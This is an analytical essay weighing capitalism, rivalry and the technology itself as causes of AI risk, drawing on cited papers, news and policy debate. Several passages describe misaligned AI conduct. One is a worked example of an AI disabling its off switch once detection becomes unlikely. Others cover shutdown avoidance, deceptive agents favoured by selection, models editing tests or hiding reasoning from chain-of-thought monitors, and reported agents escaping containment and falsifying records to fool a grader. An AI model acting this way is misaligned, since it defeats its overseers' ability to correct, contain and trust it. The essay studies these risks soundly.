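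But if each company's AI faithfully served its shareholders, the shareholders would presumably tell it to stop before the oxygen ran out. Critch avoids this problem by making the companies' real objectives opaque ones that came from training that rewarded productive business practices. So the AI in his story is also misaligned, and the story depends on a technical failure as much as on competition.

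Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explains why competition might produce such AI. He argues that natural selection needs only variation, some way for successful traits to persist, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI development has all of these, since companies build many different systems and base new ones on those that did best. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be deceptive and power-seeking for this reason. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, he thinks less scrupulous systems will outcompete them.

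Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, though they need not have bad motives. The definition of selfish behavior in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, covers an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because people then lose some control.

Hendrycks concludes too quickly that selection will make AI agents selfish. Dogs became more obedient over thousands of years of breeding because people chose which ones had puppies. Businesses likewise have good reason to reject AI agents that might embezzle money or provoke a lawsuit. Competition rewards traits that buyers want and can check for, so his prediction is most plausible for faults they can't see, such as skilful deception. It also becomes more plausible if AI systems take over choosing which agents to use.

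In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. They extend Butterick's argument about workers' political leverage to society as a whole, which also needs people as soldiers and audiences. They add that the losses would reinforce each other. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence governments that no longer needed taxes from wages. Each decision to replace people might be sensible for whoever made it, and anyone who refused would fall behind. This fills the gap in Critch's story, because most people could lose their influence even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

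How much of this depends on competition is debatable. A single government with obedient AI and no rivals could also stop needing its citizens. Rivalry mainly explains why people would keep handing over control after they had noticed the danger. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is doubtful if the process is as disruptive as the scenarios' proponents expect, since people who had lost their jobs but could still vote might well interrupt it.

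### States without a profit motive

If rivalry is enough to create danger, state programmes with no shareholders should also have taken grave risks, and Soviet ones did. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Seven years later a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Soviet specialists had known about flaws in its design and had not fixed them.

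These disasters clearly show that abolishing private ownership and the profit motive did not make dangerous technology safe, but they are weaker evidence that rivalry is the cause. The bioweapons programme fits the rivalry account best, because Soviet officials suspected that the United States was cheating too, although it had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Chernobyl was a civilian power station with no competitor, and secrecy and production targets explain that accident better than a race does. The Soviet record also does not rule out that capitalism adds dangers of its own.

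The nuclear arms race resembles AI more closely. The Western Allies began building an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for reasons of conscience. After the war the Soviet Union became the rival, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Profit had little to do with how the race began. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar. American arms manufacturers later profited from the race, but the Soviet Union had no private manufacturers and built the larger stockpile.

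The two governments eventually agreed to limits, partly because each could count the other's missiles by satellite. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are imprecise. An AI race could therefore be harder to stop than the nuclear one, even if it were also between two rivals.

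### A race for credit

Unlike these cases, a study of structural biologists has a proper comparison group. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish each one first. They compete mainly for scientific credit rather than profit, although some work in industry.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) reason that a scientist who spends longer on a protein will produce a more accurate structure, but a rival may publish first. They expect the most promising proteins to attract the most rivals. They therefore predict that scientists will rush the most important proteins and do their worst work on them.

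To test this, Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of nearly all the protein structures that scientists have solved. They began with 128,876 structures solved by X-ray crystallography, in which scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein. They narrowed these down to 20,434, mainly by keeping only the first structure of each protein and only papers that presented a single structure. They estimated how promising each protein was by predicting how often other scientists would cite the finished work, based on facts that scientists could see before starting, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

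Hill and Stein scored quality by combining three measures: how much detail the X-ray data contained, how well the proposed structure fitted data that the scientist had set aside for checking, and how many of its bond angles were implausible. The archive calculates or validates these scores itself, so nobody can inflate them. To identify races, they looked for proteins that a second team had already submitted when the first team's structure came out.

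Proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins at the 10th. Scientists finished their work on them more than two months faster, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of each protein, in case promising proteins are harder to solve, and the results hardly changed. When they compared projects run by the same lead scientist, about three quarters of the quality gap remained, though the difference in speed shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

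The comparison group is structural genomics teams, which the American government funds to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They care much less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, against more than 80% of other scientists' structures. The link between a protein's promise and poor-quality work was weaker for these teams than we would expect if promising proteins were just harder. Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists in several fields and randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought a project was very competitive worked faster and ran fewer quality checks.

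The penalty for losing one of these races is modest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. The losing teams' papers received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). Scientists cut corners to avoid this penalty, so people who believe that second place in AI means bankruptcy or military defeat might cut many more.

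This is good evidence that rivalry lowers standards without a profit motive, but it has limits as a guide to AI. Later teams usually repaired the poor structures, at a total cost that Hill and Stein estimate at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody could repair an AI system that had permanently escaped human control. The genomics teams also differ from other laboratories in their funding and mission, so we can't be certain that weaker competition explains all of the difference. Finally, institutions created the race itself. Journals and universities reward whoever publishes first, while the government made room for more careful work by paying some teams to do something else.

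### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland has the nearest thing in AI to a structural genomics team. In 2025, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus, along with its code and documentation of its training data. They excluded web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, even when the owners opted out after the pages were collected. A company competing for customers would struggle to justify giving up that data, let alone telling its rivals how it had trained the model.

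Apertus is evidence that public developers can accept some kinds of restraint that private ones usually avoid. It is much weaker evidence on whether public ownership would make frontier AI safe. The model is well behind the frontier, so its developers have never had to choose between safety and keeping a lead. They had public money, no race to win and a fairly weak system, and any one of these could explain why Apertus seems harmless. A public laboratory racing to build the world's most capable AI would be a better test.

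### State direction and competition in China

China combines state direction with fierce commercial competition. The government sets priorities for AI and provides or steers part of the investment, but Tencent and Alibaba are companies with shareholders. China therefore offers some evidence of how AI develops when a powerful state has a large say, but not of how it would develop without capitalism.

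*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column about Chinese AI safety, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Only 3.6% came with a published safety report. This began to change in autumn 2026. Tencent released an 81-page account of its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of extreme risks. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro.

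Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and to growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. She thinks the Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, because machines that nobody controls could threaten its hold on power. If she is right, a government can push companies towards safety even during a race. But her evidence covers only a few months, and a published report doesn't prove that a model is safe.

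### Washington and Beijing

The rivalry account also depends on there being a race, and it is less clear than American politicians suggest that the United States and China are in one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the Trump administration has promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This could be due to a shortage of chips as much as to choice. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House report that says the United States has 74% of the world's computing power.

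Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in racing. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, because each side would be unsure how strong the other was and might fear that a breakthrough by the other would soon leave it defenceless. Or both sides might lose control of what they had built. Older arms races posed the first two dangers but nothing quite like the third, since a country that builds more missiles than its enemy still controls them. A government that took the risk of losing control seriously would want its rivals to be careful too, and might even help them to be.

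Trump objects to slowing down on the grounds that the United States must keep its lead over China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Kumari reports that he wants outside evaluators inside the labs, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement. He doesn't want companies to halt training, and he accepts a limit on how far they can slow down because he thinks Chinese projects would overtake them if they gave up more than their current lead.

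Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and preventing smuggling and theft. If China fell behind as a result, there would be more time for safety work. But these measures could also convince Chinese leaders that the race is real and that they must win it, which Rendall and colleagues want to avoid. Both effects are plausible, and they could happen together.

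Diplomacy has produced little so far. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), by Axios, reported that a summit in September led to a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. The only line about AI in China's official account was that it should stay under human control. According to Thorbecke, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders did not want AI to be autonomous in major military actions, which she calls the lowest imaginable bar. Still, the leaders would have had no reason to discuss AI at all if they saw no shared danger.

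Governments can also pressure a lab directly. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), by The Next Web, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

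In this dispute a private company wanted limits and a government refused them, so the pursuit of profit is a poor explanation. A nationalised Anthropic would have found it even harder to object. But the case doesn't show that the government refused out of fear of China, because the Pentagon may just have disliked a supplier telling it what it could do.

### What capitalism adds to the race

Critics of capitalism can accept most of this and reply that institutions determine how many rivals there are and what they compete for. A comment by Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who helped Critch develop his idea of agent-agnostic processes, gives this reply some support. Gilbert explains that the idea directs attention to the structure of the market as a whole. He would ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, and whether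 unions exist. These all differ between capitalist countries, and between capitalism and other systems.

Capitalism probably does make the race faster. A company keeps the income from the chips it owns, so if it expects AI to be profitable, it will buy as many as its investors will fund. An official in a planned economy could order the same chips but would not get rich from them. The official's government would also have to worry about unrest if AI put millions of people out of work, a problem that a company can leave to others. A planned economy might still build frontier AI for military reasons, as the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, but perhaps later and with fewer competing projects.

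The economic system also affects what the winner gets. Biologists race for credit and armies for weapons, while AI companies race for revenue. If Butterick is right, much of that revenue will come from employers who want to replace their staff, so rivalry alone can't explain why job loss is such a prominent risk of AI.

Amodei's reasoning supports the critics. If American companies could slow down by the length of their lead over China without falling behind, then China isn't preventing them from doing so. Kumari puts that lead at some months. Each company is more immediately worried about the other American companies, and Congress could change the laws they compete under to permit or require them to slow down together.

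Once that lead ran out, changing the economic system would help less. Merging the American labs into one public laboratory would end the commercial race at home but not the race between governments. Hendrycks opens his paper with a story, which he calls highly improbable, in which one laboratory dominates AI and all goes well. The story works only if everyone in the laboratory is trustworthy and stays that way.

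## The case that the technology is the cause

Hendrycks's story of one trustworthy laboratory that dominates AI does not address how its staff would get a system far more capable than themselves to do what they intend. Proponents of the technology account think nobody knows how to do this, so good motives and a lack of rivals would not be enough. Their argument begins with how developers make AI.

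### Training instead of design

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it goes wrong, someone can usually find the faulty instruction. A language model instead contains billions of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. In training, a program gives the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and changes each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this step, known as gradient descent, an enormous number of times. Later they reward the model for answers and actions they approve of, which makes similar ones more likely. Developers choose what to reward, but no one writes a goal into the model, and training produces some arrangement of numbers that earned the reward.

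In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole model works. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments and says the results sometimes surprise the people running them.

Different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. For example, a company might reward a coding assistant whenever its program passes a set of tests. The assistant might learn to aim for programs that work, or to aim for passing the tests by any means. As long as the only way to pass was to write a working program, nobody could tell which goal it had. The difference would appear once the assistant could edit the tests.

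Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use evolution to make a similar point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food, because sugar contains energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost none. In the online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they stress that many of the usual assumptions about human inventions don't hold for AI. But developers have more control than evolution did, because they can select against any bad trait that shows up in training.

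Pachocki describes two main ways to steer a model's behaviour. Developers can reward it for following written principles, which works well on average but can fail in situations unlike those in training. They can also train it on texts chosen to make it imitate good behaviour, but later training on very hard tasks can teach it to bend good-sounding reasoning to fit the task. He says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in new situations, and he doubts it will have one soon without help from more powerful AI.

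### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) against relying on a sufficiently intelligent system to work out what is right and do it. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The paper-clip machine that Chiang finds unconvincing illustrates the thesis. It would need to understand people very well to outwit them, but like a con artist, it could understand them without wishing them well.

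Some philosophers reply that anyone who grasped a moral truth would be moved to act on it. That might be true of wisdom in a richer sense, but a system could do plenty of damage with planning ability alone. A more important limit is that Bostrom's thesis removes one reason for complacency but shows only that high intelligence and bad goals can occur together, not that they are likely to. Developers train models on human writing and keep the versions that people like, so high intelligence may usually come with decent goals.

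### Reasons to avoid shutdown

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play once someone switches it off, so if it could plan well enough, it would try to prevent that. It would also play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to acquire more. The same reasoning works for almost any goal. Bostrom calls staying in operation and gaining resources instrumental goals, because they help with whatever else an agent is trying to do.

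Whether a system acts on such a reason can depend on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 points to it, and there is a 5% chance that people will shut it down first. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect 95 points. Disabling the switch takes effort worth 1 point, and people will certainly shut the system down if they catch it trying. If the chance of being caught is 10%, it can expect only 89 points from trying, so it leaves the switch alone. If it becomes more skilful and that chance falls to 1%, it can expect 98 points, so it disables the switch. Its goal has not changed, and anyone testing the less skilful version would have found nothing wrong.

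The numbers are based on a system that single-mindedly maximises its score, and real systems may not work like that. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that resources and continued operation could become useful to an AI system, but emphasise that this depends on the system and its constraints. The argument applies better to agents that pursue difficult objectives for days at a time than to a model that answers one question and stops, which has little use for extra computers. Employers who want to replace staff will pay most for such agents, so commercial demand helps determine how far the argument applies.

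### No second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers of artificial superintelligence could not learn from their failures as aviation regulators did, because a system that could overpower its makers would not let them correct it. All the earlier tests would have been on systems too weak to overpower their makers, which might have behaved well only for that reason.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's view as being that people lose control by default. On this view, a charity or a government ministry would lose control just as a company would.

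The argument's steps do not support so much certainty. They give good reasons to think that training could produce goals nobody intended, but they don't establish how far those goals would be from the intended ones, or that every such system would find killing everyone worthwhile. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that one would expect a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence. They are hardly neutral, since critics accuse their own work of endangering the world, but they are right that the argument is hard to falsify. Bad behavior by today's models seems to confirm it, while good behavior may only mean that the models are too weak to do otherwise. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, such as whether training produces unintended goals, though nobody can safely test its conclusion.

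Even if the technology is fatal in anyone's hands, institutions also matter, because laws and incentives affect whether anyone builds it. A laboratory that believed Yudkowsky and Soares would not build it.

### Warnings from inside the labs

Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, though he doesn't predict extinction. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries to reward only the results, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning.

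He says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. These problems come mostly from the models' growing abilities, so a public laboratory with equally capable models would probably have them too.

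Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports similar worries at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had decided to leave Anthropic. Coxon agreed about the danger but emphasised a different cause, the race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

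Researchers at the labs know the systems best, but outsiders may doubt their warnings because talk of terrifying power can also impress investors. Alex Bores, a New York politician quoted by Axios, complained that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Those efforts are a good reason to doubt the company's commitment to regulation, but a much weaker reason to doubt its chief scientist's account of why monitoring is getting harder, because that account is specific and doesn't make OpenAI's products look good.

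Someone can locate the danger in the technology and still think institutions will have to deal with it. Pachocki's remedies, for example, are largely institutional. He wants mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and wants governments to coordinate on future development. He also thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI, which is a problem of rivalry.

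### Older arguments about dangerous technologies

Several writers blamed technologies themselves for social dangers long before modern AI. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner considered the maxim, still used by critics of capitalism, that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, not the technology itself. He saw obvious wisdom in it, because it makes people ask who builds and uses a machine. But he thought people who took it literally would ignore the machine altogether.

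Winner held that some technologies are inherently political, because they require or strongly favour a particular arrangement of power. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which needs a strict, centralised chain of command whether the country that has it is a democracy or a dictatorship. If frontier AI becomes that dangerous, any society that has it may need similar controls, and some of the concentrated power that critics blame on capitalism would come from the technology. AI does not seem to require such controls yet, since people can download capable models and run them without anyone's permission.

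The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow argued that accidents like this are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults interact in ways that nobody expects, and tight coupling lets the trouble spread before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely cascade. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex.

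Perrow's description would fit thousands of AI agents that exchange messages and act within seconds, but not a chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to read. His theory therefore applies to some uses of AI much more than to others, and people choose those uses. Perrow's critics pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where well-trained organisations have run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few disasters. But those organisations had years of practice with equipment they understood, and AI developers mostly lack both the practice and the understanding.

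### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass, and sooner or later hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city. Bostrom considers it lucky that real nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

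The hypothesis includes a condition about institutions, although the story makes technology look like the whole cause. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary enough that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

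He gives four examples of how a technology could make the world vulnerable, and institutions have a different part in each.

| Example | What would happen | What institutions fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few of the many people who could destroy a city do so | Stop them in time |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Restrain states or settle their disputes |
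| Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people each do slight damage that adds up | Make everyone cut back |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nothing, since a well-coordinated world would also have gone ahead |

Only the physics experiment fits a purely technological account, a category Bostrom defines narrowly. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they correctly calculated that it would not. American scientists later underestimated the yield of a 1954 nuclear test, predicting 6 megatons instead of the actual 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If the atmosphere had been flammable, a similar mistake about it would have ended life on Earth.

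But suppose the scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to be sure. Bostrom thinks they would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead because they feared a German bomb. A disaster would then have been partly a failure of coordination.

AI is closer to this second version of the story. Hubinger and Pachocki know about the danger, and Pachocki wants the whole field to be able to slow down, yet their companies keep building, apart from some pauses. If the result were a catastrophe, bad luck would be a poor explanation. A disaster would be purely technological only if all the developers believed their system was safe and would have built it even without rivals.

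### Whether profit chose the methods

Critics of the industry can object that present techniques are a product of institutions. Pachocki's history of OpenAI supports this objection. Around 2017, the lab's researchers saw that several projects kept improving as they used more computing power. They sought far more of it than they had planned and concentrated on a few methods that scaled well, because they believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence AGI. He gives the same reason for OpenAI's current work on AI that improves AI, though he does not think greatly speeding up research is right for the field as a whole. A less hurried industry might have put more effort into methods people could understand.

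It might not have found any that worked, though. For decades, researchers at universities and government-funded laboratories tried to write knowledge and rules into computers by hand, and they never came close to what trained models can do. The developers of Apertus had no shareholders and were far from the frontier, but they still trained a neural network on a vast amount of text. So profit and rivalry seem to better explain why developers scaled up so fast than why they train AI at all. If training is the main source of the danger, different owners would have faced it too, though perhaps years later and with more time to prepare.

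Developers can also make the same basic technique easier or harder to monitor. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good, which could have made it less honest. Hiding it also made the model harder for rivals to copy, so it served both safety and commercial interests. When those interests conflict, for instance because a model works better when its reasoning is harder to read, the developer's institutions will matter a good deal.

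### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the argument that the technology itself drives AI's risks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They expect institutions to shape what AI does, and they don't think controlling it will require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

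They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and they would concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Engineers can give a program access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, or have it default to a safe state when something goes wrong. Their example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices suddenly plunged, also suggests an answer to Perrow. Automated trading probably contributed to the crash, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that interrupt trading, which loosened what Perrow calls coupling.

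Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is unlikely, partly because organisations test technologies before trusting them. They describe a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it control of anything important.

That deals well with a machine that takes orders too literally, but not with one that understands what people want and behaves only while they can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the model if that fails. Pachocki's account of monitoring suggests that the first line of defence is getting weaker, at least for now. The defences outside the model are the stronger part of the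 reply because they don't depend on reading its reasoning.

Their own evidence about cautious adoption is mixed. They mention a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. The failure shows why people are wary of complex models in medicine, but also that hospitals adopted one before anyone had found an elementary mistake.

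A further problem with relying on tests before deployment is that a system can gain power that no organisation chose to give it. In 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had decided to trust those agents with access to another company's systems. The incident was not a catastrophe, and better containment might have prevented it, but it runs counter to Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that the risks will come mainly from deploying AI rather than from developing it.

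The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control without alignment is enough. It also disputes their treatment of catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, one that further research might show to be zero. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations settled the matter. Astronomers could make those observations safely, but AI researchers may have no safe way to measure the risk of misalignment if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that tests on weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones.

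Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a forecast of the median outcome and leave out military AI. A median forecast could be correct even if there were a 10% chance of disaster, so it doesn't contradict Hubinger's estimate as directly as it seems to. They are also more worried about people and organisations using AI for their own ends, including what they call extractive capitalistic practices, which brings them close to the economic-system account. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, likewise want researchers to pay less attention to worst-case outcomes and more to how AI fits into society. Winner's warning applies here, because researchers who study the society around a machine still need to understand how it works.

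In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against government restrictions on which models companies can release. They write that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has been at least somewhat feasible because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas the core techniques of AI are well known and adversaries can match the most capable systems within months. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse than rely on a single point of control.

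This is a sensible objection to relying on restrictions alone, but it also supports the view that the technology is the cause. Bostrom thinks the difficulty of making nuclear material saved civilisation from the bomb. Training the most capable AI still takes enormous numbers of chips, which governments can restrict, but if others can catch up within months, that barrier won't last long. Institutions would then have a harder task with AI than they had with nuclear weapons because of the technology itself.

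## The case that markets make AI safer

Like Kapoor and Narayanan, proponents of the market account oppose government restrictions on which models companies can release. They also think AI companies already have good commercial reasons to be careful, and that badly designed rules could do more harm than good.

David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, made this case in September 2026, after Amodei had proposed pacing and Sam Altman had agreed. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. Sacks told the two chief executives to slow down without waiting for permission, because their companies set the pace at the frontier. He also denied that their motive was purely altruistic. A company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack could face huge product-liability claims, and customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. In his view,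 a company that trades some power for reliability is giving customers what they want, even if it calls this alignment.

### What customers pay for

Sacks is at least partly right, because an AI agent that ignores its instructions isn't worth much. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test, then altered the record of their work to trick the program that graded it. A business could not trust such agents to keep its books. A lab that trains this habit out of its models should sell more of them, even if nobody at the lab worries about extinction. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be safer.

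Customers can also leave easily. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) recalls asking the makers of AI gadgets at a trade show what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices. They all said they could switch to another supplier with a click. An unreliable model should therefore lose customers quickly, but so could a lab that spends an extra six months on safety tests while a rival releases a model that writes better software. Customers can compare price and ability on the day a model comes out, while a hidden fault may take months to appear. Easy switching therefore probably encourages labs to fix the faults that customers notice and spend less time on the others. In some game-theoretic models, however, competition delays releases.

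Liability could make companies care about harms that their customers never notice, by making them pay for the damage their models do to outsiders. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) prefers liability to compulsory audits because liability rises with what a product does. With insurance, a careless lab pays more even before an accident happens, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents will charge it a higher price. The insurer also has good reason to inspect the lab before covering it.

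Competition also limits how much power one company can gain. A customer who dislikes one lab's terms can buy from another, and a government with several suppliers doesn't have to obey any of them. Doctorow reports that Chinese open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers, are only about four months behind the American frontier. Nationalisation would not provide this protection, though more competitors also make the race more crowded.

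### Rules that protect incumbents

Sacks suspects that Amodei and Altman want regulation because it would hold back their competitors. The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* credits the general argument to the economist George Stigler, who pointed out about 50 years ago that big companies often benefit from regulation. They can afford to comply, while new companies may not be able to. In a hypothetical case, a $10 million annual safety audit would take 0.02% of revenue at a lab that earns $50 billion a year, but 20% at a start-up that earns $50 million.

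In *The Little Tech Agenda*, the venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the number one threat to technology start-ups. They wrote this two years before the debate about pacing, and they make their living by investing in start-ups. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) questions whether they supported Trump on principle and argues that they wanted access and power. Self-interest less obviously explains Joe Lonsdale's view. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that he, too, warns that safety rules would create an oligopoly, although he has invested in Anthropic, which would be part of it.

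Doctorow reaches a similar conclusion from the left. He thinks the AI companies are trapped in ruinous competition, because each has to pay for a new model as soon as a rival overtakes its last one. They would love to agree to stop, but antitrust law forbids it, and Chinese developers would catch up if they stopped. A government that believed superintelligence was about to kill everyone might solve both problems by exempting the companies from the law and banning the Chinese models. Doctorow thinks the talk of superintelligence is hype, and he does not claim that markets make AI safe.

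This gives the labs a plausible motive to exaggerate the danger, but we can't tell from that motive whether the danger is real. Fire is a real danger, for example, even though companies that make fire doors profit from fire regulations.

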